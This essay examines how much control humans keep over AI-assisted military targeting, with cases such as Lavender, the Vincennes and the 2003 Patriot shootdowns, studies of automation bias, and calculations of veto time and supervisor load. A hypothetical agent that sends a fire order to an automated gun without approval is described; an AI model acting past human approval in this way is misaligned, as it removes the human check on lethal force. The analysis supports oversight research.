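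Someone who chooses what to ask an AI system doesn't necessarily control what it produces. DiNapoli imagines an intelligence analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets in an area, much as one might ask it for ten restaurants. The analyst can word the request carefully, but DiNapoli argues that the analyst's control is an illusion if even the developers don't understand how the platform arrives at its list.

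Three programs that the US Army tested in 2020 show how much of the engagement cycle can happen before anyone touches a weapon. TITAN combined data from various sensors, Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and generate their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. Michael Meier, an Army legal adviser, pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't govern them. DiNapoli adds that many such tools also escape the legal reviews that new weapons go through.

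AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, make the boundary harder to find. The company Scale AI uses "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and execute such tasks alongside commanders. Tan writes in Just Security that these systems have no clear place in the Pentagon's definitions. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes AI shifting from an analytic tool to an increasingly directive member of the team.

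Suppose a commander tells an agent to stop the rocket fire coming from a valley. The agent sends a reconnaissance drone, finds a launcher, picks a gun within range and drafts the order to fire. If an officer has to approve the order, a human is in the loop. If the agent can send the order to an automated gun without approval, no human has selected the launcher as a target. The agent and the gun together are then plainly an autonomous weapon, although neither is one alone. An inspector who examined them separately would miss this, because the gun only fires at coordinates it receives and the agent is only software.

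Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes human-in-the-loop systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions". The doctrine envisions a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Initiating an action differs from selecting a target. If software proposes a strike unprompted and an officer approves it, the AI has arguably initiated the action, but the officer is still in the loop under the loop model. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

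### The kill chain as the weapon

In 2026, CSIS proposed treating the kill chain as a weapon system. Its analysts argue that the directive's definition concerns what a system does, not what it is made of, but that people look for autonomy in the drone or the missile. They would apply the definition to any agent, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

The CSIS analysts' main evidence is from Ukraine. A strike by a small piloted drone typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and CSIS sees software as the only way to coordinate so many. It expects this software will eventually make decisions across the whole chain, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. The analysts want the United States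 to build the software sooner and to have rules that cover it.

The proposal deals well with the agent and the automated gun because it counts the agent as the weapon. The CCW group's September 2026 report similarly describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can together identify, select and engage a target.

Target lists are harder to classify. The CSIS definition covers only software that can both select and engage targets. Israel says Habsora only recommends them, so it would fall outside the definition. But the analysts also write that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include Habsora and perhaps the software that schedules ammunition deliveries. The Pentagon would have to choose between these two scopes.

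The directive's words "once activated", which the proposal keeps, also fit a missile better than a command network. A crew activates a missile for a particular attack, minutes before it strikes, but a command network may run for months, so whoever switched it on can't have had today's targets in mind. The network may also need a human's approval to attack a building but not to shoot down an incoming drone. Calling the whole network one weapon would put it within the directive, but its users would still have to work out, for each kind of attack, whether the human is in, on or out of the loop.

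## Human in the loop: what an approval achieves

If a weapon can't attack until someone approves the target, that person is in the loop. The approval might stop most of the machine's mistakes or hardly any of them, depending on how much information and time the person has.

### From recommendation to decision

Software might identify a house as an enemy headquarters and recommend a strike, which an officer must then approve or reject.

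How much an approval achieves depends heavily on what the officer sees on the screen. If it shows only an address, a satellite picture and a score of 87 out of 100, the officer learns that the software rates the target highly but not why. If it also shows the intercepted calls and drone video behind the score, the officer can look for an innocent explanation.

Even then, the officer needs other information to check the evidence against. Perhaps the software flagged the house because a wanted man's phone was there. An officer who confirms that the phone was there has only repeated what the software did, and the phone may have a new owner. Fresh video of the house would be a better check, because it might show armed guards or children playing in the yard.

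Checking a target before approving an attack takes time. A glance at a picture takes seconds, but finding out who lives in a house could take days. The enemy can limit the time available, as when a missile is approaching a ship, and so can the officer's own headquarters, by demanding a certain number of targets a day.

An officer might also approve a doubtful target without trusting the software, because refusing can be harder or riskier. Approval may take one click, while a refusal may require a written reason and a conversation with an impatient commander. If the officer wrongly rejects a real headquarters, it will go on directing attacks and people will probably notice, but nobody may ever establish who was inside a family home that the officer wrongly approved as a target. On a warship, holding fire against a real attacker could kill the crew.

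### A thousand recommendations

If software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, a reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the errors leaves 80 wrong targets on the list, while one who catches 80 per cent leaves 20. Both reviewers are in the loop, although the first lets through four times as many mistakes.

Reviewing 1,000 targets at 20 seconds each takes one person about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Twenty seconds may be plenty when the targets are tanks in an open field and the picture is clear, but it is very little time to decide whether a house is a headquarters.

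The share of errors caught doesn't fully measure a review, though. A reviewer who rejects every fifth recommendation at random will also catch about 20 per cent of the errors, but will throw out 180 correct targets as well, and the remaining list will be just as unreliable as before. If the software is wrong in a share $p$ of cases, and the reviewer rejects a share $c$ of the wrong targets and a share $r$ of the correct ones, then the share of approved targets that are wrong is

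$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

When $c$ equals $r$, this is $p$, so the review has not made the list more accurate. The table compares four imaginary reviewers of the same 1,000 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught | Correct targets rejected | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
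| Rejects one in five at random | 20 | 180 | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Hasty | 20 | 18 | 962 | 80 | 8.3% |
| Careful | 80 | 90 | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |

The number of recommendations also matters. If analysts without the software would have found only 100 targets and got 10 of them wrong, they would have made an eighth as many mistakes as the hasty reviewer, who made 80, even though the reviewer's approved list is slightly more accurate.

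### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgment. In the example, automation bias lowers the share of errors the reviewer catches, and algorithm aversion raises the share of correct targets the reviewer rejects.

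*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal publication 2024) tested how readily people take such advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only 7 or 10 seconds each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after they answered, they received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct.

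Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion. When the suggestion came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

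However, it was often sensible to take the advice, because the average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. The curve shows how easily AI swayed people, which is only indirect evidence of automation bias. There is more direct evidence from the participants who did badly in practice, whose accuracy in using AI advice rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

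In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger effect. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in simulated drone strikes. In each trial they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire.

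When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, close to chance. The robot had described itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

These participants couldn't look at the symbol again, so they had to rely on memory when the robot disagreed. They also didn't know that the robot was guessing, so deferring to a partner that might remember better may have been reasonable. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it to begin with, with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who kept theirs. The task is best read as evidence of what people do when they are unsure and have no way to check. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it as a model of real targeting.

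Soldiers might behave differently from the general public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could verify the answer from the picture.

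Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Only about half the rounds contained wrong advice, so the risk when the advice was wrong was roughly twice these figures. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences, the researchers estimated that risk at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to civilians.

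By the same study's measure, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. If about half the advice was correct, participants were counted as rejecting it in around nine in ten of the rounds where it was correct. Many of them had presumably been right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

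The result for cadets is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training was the cause. The cadets were better at the task than the earlier participants, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly against 52 per cent. They also took the survey three years later, when people had more experience with AI, and they were not in battle or answering to a waiting commander. Fatigue may also matter. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which tired participants were more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve detection at the times of day when participants were alert.

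More accurate software may also make people worse reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can still leave fewer mistakes overall. If the software in the example made only 10 errors in 1,000 and the reviewer missed them all, the list would contain 10 mistakes, compared with the 20 that the careful reviewer left. But the reviewer would contribute nothing, and anyone who relied on the approval as a safeguard would be mistaken.

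### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel's military was using a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. According to Meyer's (2024) summary in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely their phone data, contacts and other characteristics matched those of known militants. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the military knew that Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate.

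According to an excerpt from the investigation published in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

If this is accurate, an officer could have performed the check perfectly, catching every woman on the list, and still missed every man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though it isn't clear that the 90 per cent accuracy figure applied to the whole list.

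The Israeli military denied much of this. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. According to Meyer, it also said that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Responding later to a Washington Post investigation, it said its AI tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and "raised the accuracy of the human-led process", according to The Jerusalem Post.

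The two sides contradict each other on what Lavender does. Both could be partly right about the human review, because humans can lead a process while checking very little, and one officer's 20-second reviews don't show that every officer was as quick. Fortune, which published Meyer's article, could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

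Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite the Washington Post investigation and argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. That would move the important human decision to an earlier stage. If commanders decide a score of 80 is good enough, an officer who follows the rules will approve someone with a score of 81, however long the review takes.

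Demand for targets may have mattered too. The Post's investigation, which NZ Herald reprinted, found that Israel used Habsora's recommendations to keep up the pace of the war. In those circumstances, a reviewer who rejects many targets slows the campaign. On either side's account of Lavender, though, a human approved the strikes and was therefore in the loop.

### The Vincennes

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was tracking the airliner, but the captain made the decision to fire.

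According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which drew on the ship's recordings, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighter jets also used. A sailor briefly picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a military aircraft still on the ground, and announced that the new contact was an F-14. The code never appeared again, but the air-defence team continued to believe that the contact was an F-14.

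Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although the petty officer's display would have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer had the same data on a console but didn't look at it before passing the report to the captain. The air-defence officer later told investigators that the data meant little to them because they had reacted to people they knew to be reliable. The captain, who was mostly watching the gunboats, had less than a minute to make the final decision.

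Checking the altitude would have taken only a glance, so neither missing data nor a lack of time fully explains the error. Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced they know what is happening misperceive evidence that doesn't fit. *The Vicennes incident*, a later analysis, examined the possibility that someone mixed up the computer's track numbers for the airliner and another aircraft, and so read the wrong altitude.

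Holding fire also looked very dangerous. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS *Stark* with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had since made clear to its commanders that they didn't have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown of a civilian airliner as a case of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation doesn't support that account. The crew misread correct measurements rather than overruling a correct identification. In endorsing the investigation's report, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type.

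A fully automatic Aegis might therefore well have shot down the airliner too. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14, and it was flying towards the ship without answering warnings. A machine programmed to shoot at any such aircraft would have fired, but one programmed to shoot only at descending aircraft would not have. The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The chairman thought it unlikely to have settled the captain's decision, while the regional commander thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

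### Designing the reviewer's job

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns policymakers against trying to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by simply adding a human. It calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering exercise of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A combined system won't necessarily have the strengths of both, though the lists suggest it will. A reviewer who has to keep up with fast software may have no time to use human judgment, so the system loses some of the machine's speed and gains little in return.

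Crootof and colleagues argue that combining people and algorithms creates problems of its own, and that the law should regulate the whole system, not just require a human somewhere in it. Policymakers would first decide what the human is for. A reviewer there to catch errors needs independent evidence, enough time and the freedom to refuse. Someone there to take responsibility needs to understand the system's limits and have authority over how the military uses it, but may not need to inspect every target. If a rule requires only "a human in the loop", a military can comply without giving that person any of these things.

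Good design and training can make approval effective. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that the Navy look at showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens, and find a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Such a display would have addressed the crew's actual mistake, because the captain wouldn't have had to depend on a shouted report. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently, while some kinds of explanation increased misplaced trust.

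Reviewers can also make up their minds before they see the machine's answer. In a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that misleading AI advice had less influence on participants who had already made their own judgment. An army could ask analysts to classify a building before they see its score. But if every building they see comes from the software's list, they already know that the software flagged it. Headquarters could fix this by mixing in buildings that the software had not flagged.

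An army could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them some recommendations it knows to be wrong, as long as it removed these before any strike. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures. If an officer approves 80 of 100 planted recommendations, their commander learns that the officer catches only 20 per cent of these errors. Without such a test, commanders may never find out how many errors their officers miss, because many mistaken approvals don't come to light.

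Training probably helps too, although the West Point results are only suggestive. But it can't correct bad orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military instructs personnel in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, and the operator may not be biased.

Most of these improvements require more time or people. A military would need 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break to give each of 1,000 targets ten minutes of review in one day. At 20 seconds a target, one reviewer could approve the same list in about five and a half hours.

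## Human on the loop: whether a veto comes in time

An on-the-loop supervisor who hesitates over a target lets the attack go ahead, unlike a reviewer, whose hesitation holds it up. A veto is useful only if the supervisor can complete it in time to prevent the harm.

### The time a veto needs

To stop a mistaken attack, the supervisor has to notice that the weapon is about to fire, understand what it is firing at, decide to intervene and then halt it. Noticing and understanding are separate problems. In slides on cockpit automation, the engineer Mica Endsley distinguishes detecting that a system has failed from working out what state it is in. A loud alarm helps a supervisor notice a problem but does little to help them understand it.

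Suppose a ship defends itself with short-range interceptors that launch automatically. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. It will hit the ship in about 29 seconds. The software takes 6 seconds to track it, and the interceptor has to leave at least 10 seconds before impact, so about 13 seconds remain for a veto. If $n$ objects arrive together, the time for each is

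$$t = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{D}{v} - t_{\text{track}} - t_{\text{launch}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the detection distance, $v$ is the speed, and the other two terms are the 6 and 10 seconds. Four missiles leave the supervisor just over 3 seconds each. One of the four might really be a friendly aircraft, but the supervisor doesn't know which, so they have to check them all.

If the supervisor takes 2 seconds to notice a launch warning, 6 to understand it, 2 to decide and 1 to press the button, a veto takes 11 seconds. That is just quick enough for one object, but checking four in turn would take 44 seconds. The object's speed matters just as much. The table shows its effect for single objects detected at 20 kilometres, assuming the supervisor takes the same 11 seconds.

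| Object | Speed | Time to reach the ship | Time left for a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 50 m/s | 400 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Jet aircraft | 250 m/s | 80 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Missile in the example | 680 m/s | 29 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Hypersonic missile | 1,700 m/s | 12 seconds | None |

To give the supervisor the same 13 seconds against the hypersonic missile, the ship would have to detect it at 50 kilometres.

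These figures also depend on the ship waiting until the last safe moment to fire. Its captain may prefer to fire earlier, to leave time for a second shot. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, the missile has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one and a 4 per cent chance of getting past two, provided the shots are independent. But if the first shot has to be fired 8 seconds earlier, only about 5 seconds remain for a veto.

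An operator can sometimes veto an attack after launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. A sailor cannot recall bullets that a Phalanx has already fired, but can stop the next burst.

### Deciding to stop and getting the order through

People may hesitate to overrule a machine even when they have doubts. In their Lieber Institute article, Jensen and Sharp expect this hesitation to grow as autonomous weapons become more accurate, because people will distrust their own judgment when it differs from the machine's. They give the example of a Soviet officer who declined to report what turned out to be a false warning of an incoming missile strike, although the computer rated its data as highly reliable.

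Jensen and Sharp want states to encourage such interventions, but also to penalise people who intervene wrongly without good reason. The penalty could discourage supervisors from intervening, because a supervisor who does nothing can blame the machine.

Even when somebody realises that an attack is a mistake, the order to stop can take minutes. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea, destroying one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain did not order anyone to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, crew members ignored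 or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The *Gettysburg*'s captain had ordered the engagement, so a human was in the loop. The case is still useful evidence about halting an engagement, because an on-the-loop supervisor also depends on other people to pass on information and orders. The crew did not know that the system for recognising friendly aircraft was faulty, and the ship had lost its data link several times in the hours before. The delay was more than twenty times the 13 seconds in the example. A single supervisor with a stop button beside the screen would surely be faster, but only if the screen showed that the target was friendly.

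### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

People who monitor an automated system tend to be slower to detect its failures and take over than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The name is confusing in debates on weapons because it refers to a supervisor who has lost touch with the task, and that supervisor may well still have a stop button and so be on the loop.

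Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, gave participants a navigation task and an expert system to help with it, meaning software that applies programmed rules to reach decisions. They varied how much control participants kept, then made the system fail and measured how long participants took to decide without it.

Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Participants who kept more control over the task lost less of it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it. If so, keeping a supervisor awake and looking at the screen won't fully solve the problem.

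Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While the automation worked, people benefited most when it carried out the actions for them. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This is discouraging for on-the-loop weapons, which carry out attacks themselves and need a human mainly when something goes wrong.

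*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) tested a task closer to operating a weapon. In one condition, a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than when everything was automated. Having to release the weapon seems to keep people engaged, which favours requiring human approval over relying on a veto when there is time for approval.

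The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014). It found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. Weapons designers make roughly the same change when they move from software that identifies objects to software that recommends or chooses targets.

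Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in reasonably complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Research on cars also gives some reason for caution. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found that supervising partial automation disrupted drivers' mental workload, while others found a workload similar to manual driving. The experiments are good evidence that monitoring can slow people down, but a ship's designer can't take a number of seconds from them for the calculation above.

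Skills can also fade when people stop using them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". The Army attributed this to 12 years of training that focused on ballistic missiles. So automation wasn't the only cause, but an operator who can't interpret an aircraft's track will struggle to judge whether to veto an attack on it.

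### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, and the other nine succeeded against ballistic missiles, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led its study of what had gone wrong. The study began when the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

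On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, which seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, instantly killing both men in the Tornado.

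The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, blames many things:

- The Army had programmed Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.
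- The battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded one of the codes it could have used to query the aircraft.

The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and the instructions to aircrew. US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

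It isn't clear which mode the battery was using. The British inquiry describes a crew who decided to launch, which would put a human in the loop. But Hawley writes that commanders responded to the shootdown by putting launchers on standby so that Patriot could "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that at least some batteries were already using it. The crew had a minute, which was enough time to press a button in either mode, but they had no reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

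Commanders introduced the standby arrangement to give themselves a second look before a launch. It failed on 2 April near Karbala. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

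The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries and the centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The accounts differ on whether anybody meant to fire. In Hawley's account, a human on the loop removed the last obstacle to an attack without realising it, while in Central Command's, a human in the loop ordered the attack, relying on several reports that shared the same error.

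The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch, but Central Command disciplined nobody. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and doubted that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, blamed the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft, poor communication between air defence systems, and Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol. It noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If, for illustration, the software had classified 99.9 per cent of those flights correctly and mistaken the rest for missiles, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would have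 been false. Crews trained to trust the system without question would then have been wrong about most alarms.

Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but this information did not reach operator training. The Army board criticised training based on "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Later changes taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added oversight of firing decisions. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He considers an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice, although the loop model would still classify that crew as on the loop.

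### How many weapons one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage the fan-out. If a machine needs attention for an interaction time $IT$, and can then be left alone for a neglect time $NT$ before its performance becomes unacceptable, the fan-out is

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = 1 + \frac{NT}{IT}$$

A drone that needs 10 seconds of attention and then flies by itself for 50 has a fan-out of 6. The operator attends to six drones for 10 seconds each and returns to the first just as it needs help again. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, each drone takes 15 seconds of the operator's time and the fan-out falls to about 4.

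The formula assumes that the machines are alike, that the operator handles one at a time, and that their need for attention can be spread out evenly. These assumptions are reasonable for robots mapping a building but too optimistic for a veto. A robot that has to wait for its operator usually just loses time, as does a drone that needs approval before it attacks, but a drone on the loop attacks while its operator is busy with another one.

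Suppose each drone picks a target at random moments, on average once every ten minutes, and the operator needs 10 seconds to check it. The formula gives a fan-out of 60. But even with 20 drones, there is about a 27 per cent chance that another drone will pick a target while the operator is checking the first. When that happens, if a veto has to come within 13 seconds, the operator will usually finish the second check too late. With 60 drones, the chance of an overlap is about 63 per cent, and the operator has no spare time. Overlaps would probably be more common in real attacks, since several drones may find the same column of vehicles at once.

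Swarm demonstrations can therefore give a misleading impression of supervision. The soldier shown on Chinese state television with more than 200 drones and STM's operator with 20 Kargus demonstrate how many drones one person can send out, but not how many mistaken attacks that person could stop. A useful trial would plant several wrong targets at once and count the vetoes that came before impact. It should also run for hours, since a fresh operator who expects a test will be unusually alert.

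An operator could supervise more drones by vetoing a whole group at once. If one drone dives at an ambulance, the operator could order all of them to stop. This saves time but also cancels the correct attacks, so an operator under pressure may hesitate to do it. The designers could instead make the drones queue, so that each attacks only after the operator has had the full 13 seconds to veto it, but the swarm would then attack no faster than its operator can check targets.

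### When the link fails

A sailor can stop a ship's gun from a console on board, but the supervisor of a distant drone depends on a radio link. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes the interface as what an operator uses to monitor, deactivate or override a weapon. If the link fails, the supervisor can no longer do any of these, and if the drone keeps selecting targets, the human is out of the loop.

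A slow link can have much the same effect. If video takes 2 seconds to reach the operator and the stop command takes 2 seconds to return, the operator has only about 9 of the example's 13 seconds left and needs 11 to veto.

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact.

| What the weapon does after losing the link | Human's position in any later attack | Main drawback |
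|---|---|---|
| Stops attacking and returns or lands | No attack takes place | An enemy can disarm it by jamming |
| Circles until the link returns | On, once the link is back | It uses up its battery and may be shot down |
| Attacks only targets an operator has already selected | In | The scene may have changed since the selection |
| Continues to select targets | Out | Nobody can stop a mistake |

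A stop command alone is a poor safeguard, because the weapon keeps attacking if the command doesn't reach it. In a safer design, a drone receives a signal every second that permits it to continue, and it stops attacking if the signals cease. If designers let it miss five signals in a row, so that brief interference doesn't end every mission, it can still attack for about five seconds with nobody able to intervene.

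The temptation to remove this safeguard is strongest where the enemy jams most, because an army that loses half its drones to jamming has a good military reason to let them carry on alone. The Russian V2Us without modems go further, since they have no link at all. For a commander who won't accept an out-of-the-loop weapon, the third option in the table is probably the best compromise, provided that the operator selected particular targets recently enough to trust the choice.

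The Tornado shootdown involved a different lost link, between the Patriot crew and the people who might have told them that the "missile" was a British jet. The crew were beside their controls and could have held their fire. Operators can therefore keep the ability to veto an attack but lose the information that would lead them to use it.

### When approval would be too slow

The best argument for putting a human on the loop is that a ship could be sunk in the time it takes to get approval to fire. If ten missiles arrive within seconds of one another and an operator has to approve each interception, some will probably get through. A supervised weapon can start shooting at once, and a person can still stop it if there's time. It may protect civilians in a nearby city as well as the crew.

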